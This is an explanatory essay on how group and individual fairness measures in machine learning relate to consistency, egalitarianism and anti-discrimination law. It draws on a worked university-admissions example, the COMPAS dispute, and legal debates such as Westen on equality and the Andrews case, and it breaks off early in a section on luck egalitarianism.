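# How machine-learning fairness measures relate to consistency, egalitarianism and anti-discrimination law

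## The two families of fairness measure and the principles they are said to express

Fair machine learning is the part of computer science that deals with unfair treatment by predictive models. These models learn from past records and help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a university place or bail. Formal fairness measures for them first appeared in the mid-2000s, under the name "discrimination-aware data mining", and researchers have proposed many more since. The measures fall into two families. Group measures compare a statistic, such as a selection rate or an error rate, between groups of people. The groups are usually defined by a protected characteristic, which is a trait such as race or sex on which the law restricts differential treatment. Individual measures compare how a model treats particular people who are similar, or who differ in how well qualified they are.

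*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2020) starts with a case in which the two families seem to conflict. An employer with many applications uses a model to predict who would make a good employee, and invites the people with the best predictions to interview. The employer then finds that the model favours men and applies a technique that removes the imbalance. A man who gets no invitation after the correction complains that the employer invited women with very similar qualifications. The employer can stand by the correction, or adjust the model again so that "more qualified" men get the interviews instead.

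The correction is based on a group measure of fairness, and the man's complaint on an individual one. Many technical papers treat the two kinds of fairness as really in conflict and look for the best compromise. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) surveys that work and still describes the two families as often mathematically incompatible, which it attributes to deeper disagreement about values. Binns thinks the disagreement about values is real but doesn't correspond to the division between group and individual measures. Deciding who is right requires the exact definitions, which are easier to follow on a single set of numbers.

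### Two hundred applicants, sixty places

Suppose a university has 60 places and 200 applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. It knows each applicant's score on an admissions test with a maximum of 1600. Group A has the same pattern of scores as group B, but 100 points lower. An applicant's chance of graduating if admitted depends only on their score. It is 0.9 at 1600 and falls by 0.1 for every 50 points below that.

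| Test score | Chance of graduating | Applicants from B | Applicants from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 0.9 | 10 | 0 |
| 1550 | 0.8 | 20 | 0 |
| 1500 | 0.7 | 20 | 10 |
| 1450 | 0.6 | 20 | 20 |
| 1400 | 0.5 | 30 | 20 |
| 1350 | 0.4 | 0 | 20 |
| 1300 | 0.3 | 0 | 30 |

A cutoff of 1500 fills the places exactly, with 50 people from B and 10 from A. Multiplying down the columns shows that 66 people in B and 46 in A would graduate if admitted. The base rate, which is the share of a group that has the outcome the model tries to predict, is therefore 66% for B and 46% for A. The table doesn't explain why group A scores lower. Either worse schools or less time spent studying would produce these numbers.

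### Group measures

The oldest group measure is statistical parity, which requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups:

P(admitted | group A) = P(admitted | group B).

The 1500 cutoff fails this measure because it admits 10% of group A and 50% of group B. To meet the measure, the university would have to take 30 people from each group. The top 30 in B all scored 1550 or more, while the top 30 in A include scores as low as 1450. So twenty applicants from B with a score of 1500 would lose their places, and twenty from A with 1450 would gain places. Those twenty from B are in the same position as the man in the interview case.

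Statistical parity also has well-known weaknesses as a general definition of fairness. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gives three examples of unfair conduct that satisfies it. In the first, the most talented members of a minority go into engineering while the most talented members of the majority go into finance. A recruiter who looks for finance students in both groups selects equal proportions of each but misses the minority's most talented members. In the second, a firm deliberately picks unqualified members of a group so that it can later point to their failure. In the third, an advertiser shows a product to people likely to want it in one group and people unlikely to want it in the other, so the groups have equal exposure but only one responds.

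Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, add a different objection. If base rates differ, statistical parity rules out even a perfect prediction. A university with unlimited places and perfect foresight, which admitted exactly the people who would go on to graduate, would take 66% of B and 46% of A and so fail the test. It is hard to call that predictor discriminatory, they argue, since it simply matches what actually happens. (Someone who thinks that the difference in graduation is itself the product of injustice will be less impressed.)

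Their alternative is equalised odds. It requires the decision to be independent of group membership once the true outcome is fixed. For a yes-or-no decision this comes to two equations, one for each outcome:

- equal true positive rates: P(admitted | would graduate) is the same in A and B;
- equal false positive rates: P(admitted | would not graduate) is the same in A and B.

With the 1500 cutoff, the 50 people selected from B include 39 of that group's 66 future graduates, a true positive rate of 59%. The ten selected from A include 7 of 46, or 15%. The false positive rates are 32% for B (11 of 34) and 6% for A (3 of 54). A future graduate from B is therefore about four times as likely to be selected as one from A. Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker test, equal opportunity, which requires only that the true positive rates be equal.

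Equalised odds requires information that statistical parity does not. A real university never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have graduated; in the example, this is assumed to be known. An auditor can compute statistical parity from the decisions alone, and Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, connect this to the measure's popularity in legal and professional frameworks.

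Equal calibration, the remaining main group measure, requires that a given score correspond to the same observed frequency of the outcome in every group:

P(graduates | score s, group A) = P(graduates | score s, group B), for every score s.

The example satisfies this by construction, since 70% of the applicants with 1500 would graduate whichever group they come from. Predictive parity is a related measure that makes the same comparison for everyone above the cutoff taken together. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, points out that a well-calibrated score can fail predictive parity at a particular cutoff, as the score in the example does. Of the applicants admitted, 78% from B would graduate and 70% from A, because B's include many with 1550 and 1600, while A's all have 1500.

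| At the 1500 cutoff | Group B | Group A |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (statistical parity) | 50% | 10% |
| True positive rate (equalised odds) | 59% | 15% |
| False positive rate (equalised odds) | 32% | 6% |
| Graduates among those admitted (predictive parity) | 78% | 70% |
| Graduates among applicants scoring 1500 (equal calibration) | 70% | 70% |

Several published sources misstate these definitions, so the direction of the conditional probability is worth checking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry calculates the false positive rate by dividing the false positives by everyone predicted to have the trait. The correct denominator is everyone who lacks the trait, because the rate is P(predicted positive | actually negative). In the example, the encyclopedia's formula gives 22% for group B and 30% for group A, which reverses the groups' order, since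 the true rates are 32% for B and 6% for A. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a paper against equal false positive rates as a test of fairness, defines that rate correctly but describes a false negative as a "high risk" defendant without a new arrest, which is a false positive. The formula that Benítez-Peña and colleagues print for predictive parity is the one for equal true positive rates.

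All these measures also depend on which groups someone chose to compare. Binns notes that a model can pass separate tests for race and sex and still treat Black women badly. Researchers call this fairness gerrymandering and have responded by testing many finer subgroups, though the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable.

### Individual measures

Dwork and colleagues responded to the weaknesses of statistical parity by proposing the first individual measure in this literature. It says that people who are similar for the purposes of the task should get similar treatment. Using it requires defining what makes people similar and what makes treatment similar.

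For the first, they assume a similarity metric: a function d(x, y) stating how far apart two people x and y are for the purposes of the decision, from 0 for no relevant difference up to 1. They expect a regulator or a civil rights organisation to propose the metric and the public to argue about it, and they concede that finding one is among the hardest parts of the whole scheme. For the second, they let the decision-maker use chance. A classifier M does not assign each person an outcome. It assigns each person a probability distribution over outcomes, written Mx, and then draws from it. The requirement is

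D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair x and y,

where D is a distance between distributions. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition: the treatment of two people may not differ by more than the people do. The simplest choice for D is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes. When the only outcomes are a place and no place, D is just the difference between the two people's chances of a place.

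The condition applies to people's probabilities of getting an outcome, not to the outcome itself. Binns paraphrases it as saying that two people who are sufficiently close should get the same outcome. Read literally, that would be far too strong. If 50 points counts as close, then applicants with 1600 and 1550 must get the same outcome, and so must those with 1550 and 1500, and so on until all the applicants are accepted or all are rejected. Probabilities avoid this because they can fall a little at each step.

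Under the raw metric, which uses recorded test scores unadjusted, let d be the gap between two university applicants' scores divided by 300. The top and bottom of the table are then at distance 1, and applicants 50 points apart are at distance 1/6. The 1500 cutoff breaks the condition because a person with 1500 is certain to get in and a person with 1450 is certain not to, so D is 1 where at most 1/6 is allowed. A lottery can satisfy the condition. For instance, the chance of a place could fall in equal steps from 69% at 1600 to zero at 1300. Each 50-point step would lower the chance by about 12 percentage points, within the permitted 17. This lottery would fill 60 places on average, with about 42 people from B and 18 from A, but around 40 of the 60 would graduate instead of 46.

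How badly the cutoff violates the Lipschitz condition depends on the scale of the metric, and a metric that placed 1450 and 1500 as far apart as two people can be would allow it. When scores vary continuously, rescaling the metric does not help. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (Zuo and Khalili, 2026) proves this for a setting in which people can improve their features through effort or expense, as students do when they take up activities that admissions officers like. Under mild assumptions, a fixed cutoff violates the condition no matter how large a constant multiplies the distance, because treatment jumps suddenly between people who are almost identical. In this setting the jump lies below the official cutoff, at the lowest level from which improving enough to reach the cutoff is still worthwhile. If the institution instead draws the cutoff at random, from a distribution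 that is nowhere too concentrated, treatment changes gradually and the condition holds.

The Lipschitz condition limits how sharply a university may distinguish between applicants, but it does not require the university to prefer better ones. If the lottery were reversed, so that the lowest scores had the best chances, it would still satisfy the condition. Giving everyone the same chance would too. Dwork and colleagues let the decision-maker pick whichever permitted classifier best serves its own aims; one lender may be looking for customers with good credit and another for customers with poor credit.

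That claim belongs to a second individual measure, the merit version. *Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) states it for a lender who repeatedly chooses among applicants from different populations and learns only from the loans it makes. With high probability, in every round, the lender must give one applicant a higher chance than another only if the first has the higher expected payoff. A less qualified person may therefore not get preference over a more qualified one. The 1500 cutoff passes this test because everyone it admits has a better chance of graduating than anyone it rejects. Splitting the places 30 and 30 fails it. The split also violates the Lipschitz condition, more severely than the cutoff did, because it admits applicants from A with 1500 and rejects applicants from B with the same score, although the distance between them on the raw metric is zero.

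Joseph and colleagues say explicitly that their measure does not require statistical parity. If one population is less creditworthy on average, a lender may give it fewer loans. Once the lender knows who the best applicants are, the measure is compatible with its aim of preferring them. While it is still learning, however, it must keep treating applicants alike until the evidence distinguishes them. In the simplest case, the number of rounds before it does usefully well grows with the cube of the number of populations instead of in proportion to it.

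### The impossibility result and the COMPAS dispute

The 1500 cutoff came out equally calibrated and a long way from equalised odds. A better choice of score would not have cured this. Replace each test score by the forecast it implies, 0.9 for 1600 and so on. If the forecasts are right on average in each group, a group's average forecast equals its base rate p. Now split the group in two. The share p who will graduate have some average forecast a, and the share 1 − p who will not have some average forecast b. Hence

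p·a + (1 − p)·b = p, and so b = (1 − a)·p/(1 − p).

Equalised odds, applied to forecasts rather than decisions, would require a and b to be the same in both groups. When p differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only if a = 1 and b = 0, meaning every forecast is certain and correct. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the general theorem that calibration and the two balance conditions can hold together only with perfect prediction or equal base rates. They also showed that approximately satisfying all three conditions requires being close to one of those two cases. In the running example, future graduates have an average forecast of 0.69 in group B and 0.50 in group A.

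The theorem followed a public dispute over COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. American courts use it in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. It does not use race as an input. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. A "positive" here is a prediction of reoffending, so a false positive harms the defendant, whereas in the admissions example it gives the applicant a place.

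ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* followed 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, for two years after they were scored, and counted every score above "low" as a prediction of reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants had a score above "low", compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants had a low score, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

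Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the tool satisfies predictive parity, and other researchers checked that it was well calibrated. ProPublica's own tables bear the company out, more or less. Of the defendants with a score above "low", 63% of the Black and 59% of the white ones did reoffend. (With the encyclopedia's misprinted false positive rate, the figures would be 37% for Black and 41% for white defendants, and the complaint would vanish.)

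Chouldechova showed how both sides could have their facts right. For any yes-or-no prediction,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR),

where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates and PPV is the share of positive predictions that come true. The base rates in the Broward County data are 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. Put those into the first factor, and give the two groups identical values of PPV and FNR. The Black false positive rate still comes out about 1.6 times the white one. The gap that ProPublica found is somewhat larger than this, at 1.9. A tool that satisfied predictive parity and sometimes raised false alarms could close the gap on this population only by overlooking a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones, which would be an imbalance of its own.

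The base rates are open to doubt. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a processing error that had raised the overall two-year rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error also distorts the predictive values, but it barely affects the false positive and false negative rates, which are computed separately for people who did not reoffend and people who did. The arithmetic behind the original charge therefore still holds. A deeper worry is that the records show arrests, not crimes, and no correction to the dataset can establish how far the two diverge in each group.

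Hardt and colleagues offer a partial solution, which keeps a calibrated score but sets a separate cutoff for each group, with some randomisation where necessary, so that the decisions satisfy equalised odds. Chouldechova's equation implies that these decisions must then fail predictive parity, so admitted applicants from one group would be more likely to graduate than those from the other.

Statistical parity and equalised odds exclude each other in much the same way. A group's selection rate is p times its true positive rate plus (1 − p) times its false positive rate, where p is the share of the group that is actually positive. If the true and false positive rates are the same across groups but p differs, the selection rates can match only when the true and false positive rates are equal, and then the model is no better than chance. Bargh and colleagues illustrate this with a bank where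 10% of younger applicants and 33% of older applicants repay their mortgages on time. Its model selects 30% of good payers and 30% of bad payers in both groups, so it satisfies both measures but doesn't help the bank tell good payers from bad ones.

These conflicts are all between group measures. Binns emphasizes this because, if two group measures can conflict as sharply as any group measure does with an individual one, the division between the two families may not be the source of the problem.

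### The usual pairing with principles

Brief, often indirect remarks on moral philosophy in the technical papers suggest that the two families stand for different ideas of fairness. Binns went through these remarks and set out the implied pairing in a table, which is restated below in this report's terms.

| Family of measure | Principles usually paired with it |
|---|---|
| Group measures | Egalitarianism, anti-discrimination |
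| Individual measures | Consistency, individual justice* |

Egalitarianism is the view that justice demands equality between people in some respect, most often equal opportunity rather than an equal share of everything. Anti-discrimination is the legal and moral norm against treating people worse because of a protected characteristic, or through a neutral rule that disadvantages their group without adequate justification. Consistency is the principle that like cases should be treated alike. It goes back to Aristotle, and critics call it empty until someone specifies what makes two cases alike.

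Binns presents the relation in the table as putative and disputes it in the rest of the paper. An individual measure can serve egalitarian ends if, for example, the similarity metric gives applicants from group A extra points for the obstacles they faced, and a group measure such as equal calibration can leave the differences between groups unchanged. The asterisk marks the pairing he trusts least, between individual measures and individual justice. Individual justice requires that each case be judged on its own particulars and not by generalisation from other cases. But a model that satisfies an individual measure still gives everyone with the same recorded features the same prediction, based on what earlier people with those features did.

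## Consistency: treating like cases alike

Consistency has the longest history of the principles in Binns's table. In Book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says a distribution is just when two people's shares are in the same ratio as their claims. Quarrels start, he writes, when equals get unequal shares or unequals get equal ones. He adds that everyone wants shares to follow merit, but democrats take merit to mean free birth, oligarchs wealth or good family, and aristocrats excellence. In Book III of the *Politics*, he argues that the best flutes should go to the best flute players rather than to those with the noblest ancestors, because noble birth doesn't help anyone play the flute.

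Lawyers and philosophers usually shorten this to "treat like cases alike". In law, the maxim mainly constrains judges. Binns cites two versions of it. The Victorian constitutional lawyer A. V. Dicey wanted judges to reach consistent results by applying fixed rules mechanically. Ronald Dworkin gave judges more room to interpret rules and principles, but still expected those with the same statutes, precedents and institutional history to arrive at the same answer. H. L. A. Hart split the idea of justice into two components, which Sinclair repeats in an article on precedent: the constant precept "Treat like cases alike", and a shifting criterion for deciding which cases are alike. (Aristotle also thought that general statements cannot do justice to some cases, a remark that belongs with individual justice.)

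Dwork and colleagues turned the maxim into the Lipschitz condition, reading "like cases" as people a small distance apart and "treated alike" as having similar chances of each outcome. This makes likeness a matter of degree, which judges and philosophers had mostly left vague. It also drops Aristotle's requirement that people with different claims get different shares, which follows from his proportion being an equation. Because the Lipschitz condition is only an inequality, it always permits giving everybody the same chances, which Aristotle would have counted as treating unequals equally.

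### Why consistency seems to favour individual measures

The technical papers rarely spell out the argument from consistency to individual measures. It needs four premises:

1. Fairness requires treating like cases alike.
2. In admissions, lending or bail, the cases are individual people.
3. The features relevant to the task show which people are alike, before anyone makes a moral judgement.
4. Group measures sometimes require different treatment for people who are alike in those features, and individual measures forbid it.

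Anyone who accepts all four premises should prefer individual measures. Fleisher reports in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* that supporters reason roughly this way. Supporters also say that individual measures catch abuses that group measures miss, such as a college that vets its majority applicants carefully but fills the minority's share of places at random. The even split of places between groups A and B also supports the last premise, at least on the raw metric.

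The premise that we can tell which cases are alike before making any moral judgement is weak. Binns observes that two people from different protected groups count as similar only if we leave their protected characteristics out of the comparison. There may be excellent reasons to leave them out, but those reasons are moral and can't be found in the data. Other features raise the same problem. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a bank refuses a Black applicant and accepts a white applicant with a higher income. If the difference in income makes the two unlike, the bank did nothing inconsistent. But some philosophers and legal scholars regard race as a social position that partly consists in things like lower income. On their view, the two applicants may be alike, in which case the bank treated them differently because of race.

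### Is equality an empty idea?

Peter Westen, an American legal scholar, took this difficulty much further in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982). He identified equality with the maxim that likes should be treated alike and argued that the maxim has no content of its own. Burton, in *Comment on "Empty Ideas"* (1982), sets out the argument step by step before attacking it. If "alike" means alike in every respect, the maxim applies to nobody, because no two people are identical. If it means alike in some respect, the maxim would require the same treatment for everybody, because any two people have something in common. Nobody intends either meaning, so "alike" must mean morally alike in some particular respect. But calling people morally alike already relies on a standard for how to treat them.

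Westen argued that once we have the standard, we can simply apply it. If a rule gives the vote to all adult citizens, two adult citizens both get the vote because of the rule, and saying that they deserve equal treatment adds nothing. He also thought that saying this does harm, because people mistake equal treatment for an independent source of rights and then reason incorrectly. He wanted lawyers and moral philosophers to stop using equality as an explanation.

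Chemerinsky (1983), in *In Defense of Equality*, replied that Westen had proved only the obvious point that equality is insufficient by itself. He thought it may still be necessary, because without the concept we could not explain why a difference in treatment matters. He also denied that the confusions Westen complained of are inherent in the idea, and accused Westen of keeping equality under another name. Westen (1983), in *The Meaning of Equality in Law, Science, Math, and Morals*, maintained his position, using the Declaration of Independence to argue that equality is empty because of what the word itself means.

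Suppose a rejected applicant who scored 1500 learns that someone else with 1500 got in. For Westen, the other person's admission is at most evidence that the university misapplied its own rule. For a defender of equality, the comparison can be a grievance in itself. Peters (1997) agrees with Westen that the traditional wording is a tautology, but identifies a version that isn't, in which the treatment of one person is itself a reason to treat a like person the same way. The two views differ when the first decision was a mistake. If the university admits one person with 1300 through a clerical error, Peters's version gives the other 29 applicants with 1300 a claim to admission that Westen's view does not, though few admissions officers would grant it.

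Other critics objected to Westen's definition. They distinguished the formal principle, that likes should be treated alike, from substantive principles of equality, such as "racial differences should be considered irrelevant". Hardly anyone disputes the formal principle, but the substantive ones are controversial because they specify which differences matter. Westen would not call them principles of equality, so the disagreement is partly about what "equality" means. A similarity metric is a substantive principle in this sense, because it defines mathematically which differences count.

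Burton argued instead that rules are just as empty as equality. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", but the text doesn't settle whether this protects a person who hangs the Governor in effigy. "Speech" could mean talking, political expression or any expression, and the act could be described as a protest or as an injury to the Governor. A court has to decide whether hanging an effigy is more like making a critical speech or more like hanging a real person, so applying the rule still requires comparing cases. If emptiness is a reason to give up equality, it is also a reason to give up rules, and legal argument would become impossible. Burton took this as proof that Westen's method was wrong.

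Westen's criticism of the maxim applies in part to individual measures, because the Lipschitz condition has no content until someone supplies the metric d. Schauer, in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, makes the same point about legal precedent, and says that the maxim is close to a useless tautology without a substantive criterion of likeness. But Westen's further claim, that the maxim becomes redundant once we have the criterion, doesn't apply to these measures. He assumed that the standard that makes people alike also settles how to treat them, and a similarity metric doesn't settle that. Under the raw metric, the university may favour high scores or low ones, but it may not use its 1500 cutoff, a restriction that its own rule would never have produced.

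### The Andrews case

Some critics think the maxim is worse than empty. Gowder (2023) collects complaints from Derrick Bell, Morton Horwitz and Catharine MacKinnon that the demand to treat like cases alike can entrench a hierarchy. If the law may not take account of one race's dominance over another, it may not respond with affirmative action either, and the hierarchy persists in the name of equality. This criticism is compatible with Westen's view that the maxim is empty if people who use it add their own content without saying so, usually by accepting existing differences without question. That content, rather than the maxim itself, would then entrench the hierarchy.

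The Supreme Court of Canada's *Andrews v. Law Society of British Columbia* (1989) shows how this worry can change the law. British Columbia allowed only Canadian citizens to become lawyers. Mark Andrews, a British subject who lived permanently in Canada and met every other requirement, challenged the rule under section 15 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which guarantees equality. The provincial Court of Appeal ruled for him using the "similarly situated" test, which asks whether a law treats people differently when they are in a similar position with regard to the law's purpose. According to a Government of Canada summary, the Supreme Court upheld the result but rejected the test.

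Justice McIntyre, who wrote the analysis of equality, objected that judges could use the test to justify the Nuremberg laws, because those laws treated all Jews similarly. The test lets the legislature define a category and requires only uniform treatment within it. The court instead considered a law's effects on the people concerned, and whether it imposed burdens or withheld advantages. LEAF, a women's legal organisation that intervened in the case, says in its summary, *Andrews v Law Society of British Columbia 1989*, that it argued that equality sometimes requires different treatment and that the same treatment can allow inequality to continue. Sheppard's *Recognition of the Disadvantaging of Women* (1989) describes the judgment as a rejection of "equality as sameness of treatment".

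The court did not follow Westen's advice to do without equality. It still described equality as a comparative concept, which requires looking at the condition of other people. It objected that a law can pass the comparison and still be unjust, depending on who chose the categories. The Court of Appeal had sensibly compared Andrews with other qualified applicants and reached the right result, but its test could have produced a badly wrong one. Cohen, in *Is Equal Protection Like Oakland?*, finds the same gap in American constitutional law, where no standard derived from equality itself can establish who is "similarly situated".

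### How group measures treat like cases alike

If likeness depends on a criterion from outside, supporters of group measures can supply one too. The simplest point in their favour is almost trivial. A typical machine-learning model gives the same output whenever it gets the same input, at least until someone retrains it. Binns notes that models satisfying a group measure are consistent in this sense, just as models satisfying an individual one are. Suppose the university sets a cutoff of 1550 for group B and 1450 for group A. It then treats any two applicants with the same score and the same group identically. (Of course, so would a university that rejected everyone from group A.)

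By this standard the Lipschitz condition can make decisions less consistent. In the running example, 30 applicants scored 1500, and a cutoff of 1500 admits all of them. The lottery that satisfies the Lipschitz condition admits about 14 and turns away about 16, although all 30 have the same score and are identical under the raw metric. Dwork and colleagues would answer that all 30 had the same chance, but Dicey's judge, who was supposed to apply a rule, would struggle to defend a decision that way. Some group measures also need lotteries, as in the method that Hardt and colleagues use to reach equalised odds.

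The encyclopedia's entry makes a case for group measures by arguing that the maxim "treat like cases alike" can support both sides of the COMPAS dispute. ProPublica asked for equal error rates, comparing defendants who were alike in outcome, while Northpointe asked for predictive parity, comparing defendants who were alike in score.

The entry describes the people whom equalised odds treats as alike as "equally likely to recidivate", which is too loose. Equalised odds compares people who had the same actual outcome, whatever could have been predicted about them. In the admissions example, everyone with the same likelihood of graduating has the same test score and so gets the same decision, yet equalised odds still fails by a wide margin. The measure is a strange guide for the person deciding, who doesn't yet know the outcome, but a good one for an auditor reviewing past decisions.

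Predictive parity and equal calibration better fit the other half of Aristotle's maxim, that unlike cases must be treated differently. They require that people with the same score have the same outcomes on average, whichever group they belong to, so groups of people whose average outcomes differ should not have the same score. The philosopher Brian Hedden, whose argument the encyclopedia reports, thinks calibration is necessary for fairness for a related reason. He argues that if a score of 7 meant a 60% risk for one group and a 40% risk for another, the tool would be treating people differently because of their group. Lily Hu replies that everyone belongs to many groups. A tool can be calibrated for Black and white people and for men and women, but unless its predictions are perfect, it cannot be calibrated for every possible group, so a score does not mean the same thing whatever group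 a person belongs to.

Benjamin Eva goes further and wants each group's average score to match its base rate, because he thinks it would be unfair to treat a riskier group as no riskier than another. The encyclopedia gives airport security as a counterexample. Some passengers are more likely than others to be carrying a weapon, yet everyone puts their bags through the scanner, and most people think fairness requires this. If so, fairness does not always require treating unlike cases differently, and it may be right to leave that requirement out of the Lipschitz condition.

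Individual measures still have the advantage of comparing pairs of people, whereas group measures compare averages. Under equalised odds, applicants who would go on to graduate have the same average chance of a place in group A as in group B, but one of them may have a far better chance than another in the same group. Anyone who thinks the maxim of treating like cases alike protects each pair of people therefore has a reason to prefer the form of an individual measure, though this doesn't help them choose the similarity metric.

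### Fleisher's objections to similarity as a definition

Supporters of individual measures sometimes make the stronger claim that fairness means treating similar people similarly. Fleisher gives four arguments against this. He starts with a system that advises a college to reject every applicant. It treats similar people similarly because it treats everyone the same, but applicants who could have succeeded can still complain of unfairness. In another of his cases, the makers of a recidivism tool that satisfies the Lipschitz condition raise everybody's risk score by the same large amount for no reason. Anyone can construct more examples by taking a system that passes the test and making its outcomes equally worse for everyone. Similar treatment is therefore not sufficient for fairness, though it may be necessary.

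Fleisher knows of no reply to this, but there is one. The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished comparative justice, where what a person is due depends on how others fare, from non-comparative justice, where it doesn't. The encyclopedia notes that some people reserve "fairness" for the comparative kind. They could say that rejecting everyone is unjust but not unfair. This reply saves the definition by narrowing it, so a fair system may still be indefensible.

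Fleisher's most important argument concerns prior moral judgements. He compares two universities that use models trained on their past admissions decisions. At the first, the committee preferred white applicants, and so does the model. The model is highly accurate at picking successful students because racism on campus holds Black students back. The second university adds points to Black applicants' scores on the SAT, a standard American admissions test, to allow for possible bias in the test and less access to preparation. Its metric might place a white applicant with 1400 close to a Black applicant with 1250. Each university's model satisfies the Lipschitz condition under some metric. Fleisher thinks that even people who reject affirmative action should see that the second university behaves better than the first, but the idea of similarity doesn't explain why.

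This example also counts against deriving the metric from facts alone. Dwork and colleagues say that a metric should ideally express "ground truth" and otherwise society's best approximation to it, though they allow for deliberate adjustments. At Fleisher's first university, a metric that accurately recorded who succeeds would incorporate the effects of racism. Forbidding any use of race doesn't solve the problem either. Fleisher discusses a method by Yurochkin, Bower and Sun that requires the same result for a person when only their protected characteristics change. It would stop the first university's use of race, but also the second's, so adopting it would settle the dispute about affirmative action without justifying the answer.

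Several researchers have tried to learn similarity metrics by asking human judges which people are alike, on the theory that people recognise fairness when they see it. Asking many judges cancels out random errors but not a bias that most of the judges share, and Fleisher cites decades of psychological research on biases that people are unaware of. He recommends checking a learned metric against group fairness measures, because a small bias in each comparison may show up only in the totals for a group.

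Fleisher's remaining argument is that some values have no common scale, so no metric can combine them. A college is choosing between Bridget, who has a record of charity work, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Their grades and SAT scores are the same, and the committee can't decide. Then Claire retakes the test and gains 20 points. The committee still can't decide, although it would clearly prefer the new Claire to the old one. Fleisher reads the indecision as near-zero distance: d(Bridget, old Claire) ≈ 0 and d(Bridget, new Claire) ≈ 0. But the distance between the old and the new Claire must be noticeably greater than zero. That breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour:

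d(old Claire, new Claire) ≤ d(old Claire, Bridget) + d(Bridget, new Claire).

Letting d violate the triangle inequality, as Dwork and colleagues do in a footnote, doesn't help much. If Bridget must have almost the same chance as both the old Claire and the new one, the two Claires must have almost the same chance as each other, however far apart d places them. A better answer is that Fleisher has confused similarity with equal merit. Bridget and Claire are very different people whom the committee can't rank. If the metric places them far apart, the inequality holds and the problem disappears. But the Lipschitz condition then allows the college to give one of them a place for certain and the other no chance, in the kind of hard choice where an applicant might want some protection.

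Fleisher considers the reply that individual measures are still useful because a metric can collect moral judgements made elsewhere. People first decide, case by case or by public argument, which differences should count. The metric combines those decisions, and checking the Lipschitz condition then shows where a model departs from them. Fleisher calls this promising for tasks where a coherent metric exists. That seems right, and the work is worthwhile because a model may process millions of applications, far too many for a committee to compare every pair by hand.

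Poe and El Mestari (2023), in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, likewise describe individual fairness as a tool for implementing fairness once somebody has defined it. They conclude that the technical literature contains only one real conception of fairness, which is similar outcomes between groups to the benefit of the underprivileged. But group measures also depend on prior judgements about which groups to compare and whether to compare them by outcome, score or selection rate. If this dependence disqualifies the Lipschitz condition as a conception of fairness, it also disqualifies statistical parity.

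### Sharp cutoffs

If everyone agreed on a metric, the maxim would no longer be empty, but it might be too strong. Benjamin Johnson and Richard Jordan have written the maxim as a condition on distances between cases, much as Dwork and colleagues did. As Fleisher discusses, this condition forbids sharp cutoffs such as a minimum driving age. Someone who turns 17 tomorrow is as good a driver as someone who turned 17 today, yet the law lets only one of them drive. To comply, the state would have to extend permission to drive gradually with age. Learner permits and restrictions on new drivers do a little of this, but each stage has its own sharp cutoff. Johnson and Jordan also found that plausible weaker versions of the maxim, which don't use a metric, are too weak to help anyone pursue justice.

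Johnson's (2018) working paper, *Should Like Cases Be Decided Alike?*, called the maxim that like cases should be decided alike "always either unhelpful or pernicious" as a matter of theory and denied that it has moral force of its own. Johnson and Jordan (2025) take a softer view in the published article of the same title. They reject the charge that the maxim is vacuous, and derive from it both Aristotle's principle of proportionality and Dworkin's principle of integrity, under which judges should decide cases as parts of one coherent scheme. They now object that the maxim settles far more cases than its supporters would want, often in ways that most philosophers and legal theorists would reject.

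A minimum driving age is consistent in Dicey's sense, because officials apply the same rule to everyone, but not in the Lipschitz sense, because people who barely differ get very different treatment. The same is true of the 1500 cutoff. Sharp rules can be justified because people can plan around them, and officials can apply them easily and with little room for favouritism. These justifications don't depend on how alike two people are, so a university that keeps its cutoff can acknowledge that applicants with 1490 and 1500 are nearly the same and still defend treating them differently.

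## Luck egalitarianism and the case for equality between groups

Fleisher's second university added points to Black applicants' test scores. The maxim of treating like cases alike could not explain why this might be better than what the first university did. Egalitarians argue that if some applicants scored lower because of worse schools or less money, and had no say in either, a university that doesn't adjust their scores puts them at a disadvantage because of bad luck. Luck egalitarians hold more generally that it is unjust for people to be worse off because of circumstances they did not choose.

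### Luck, choice and talent

*Luck egalitarianism* (Brouwer and Kloeg, 2025) traces the view to two articles that Ronald Dworkin published in 1981. Critics of John Rawls's theory of justice, the leading one at the time, complained that it sent money to people who were poor because they would not work. Dworkin responded by distinguishing option luck, which is how a deliberate gamble turns out, from brute luck, which is how a risk turns out when nobody gambled. Luck egalitarians usually want the state to compensate people for bad brute luck, such as a meteorite destroying their house, but not for bad option luck, such as a fall in the price of shares they bought.

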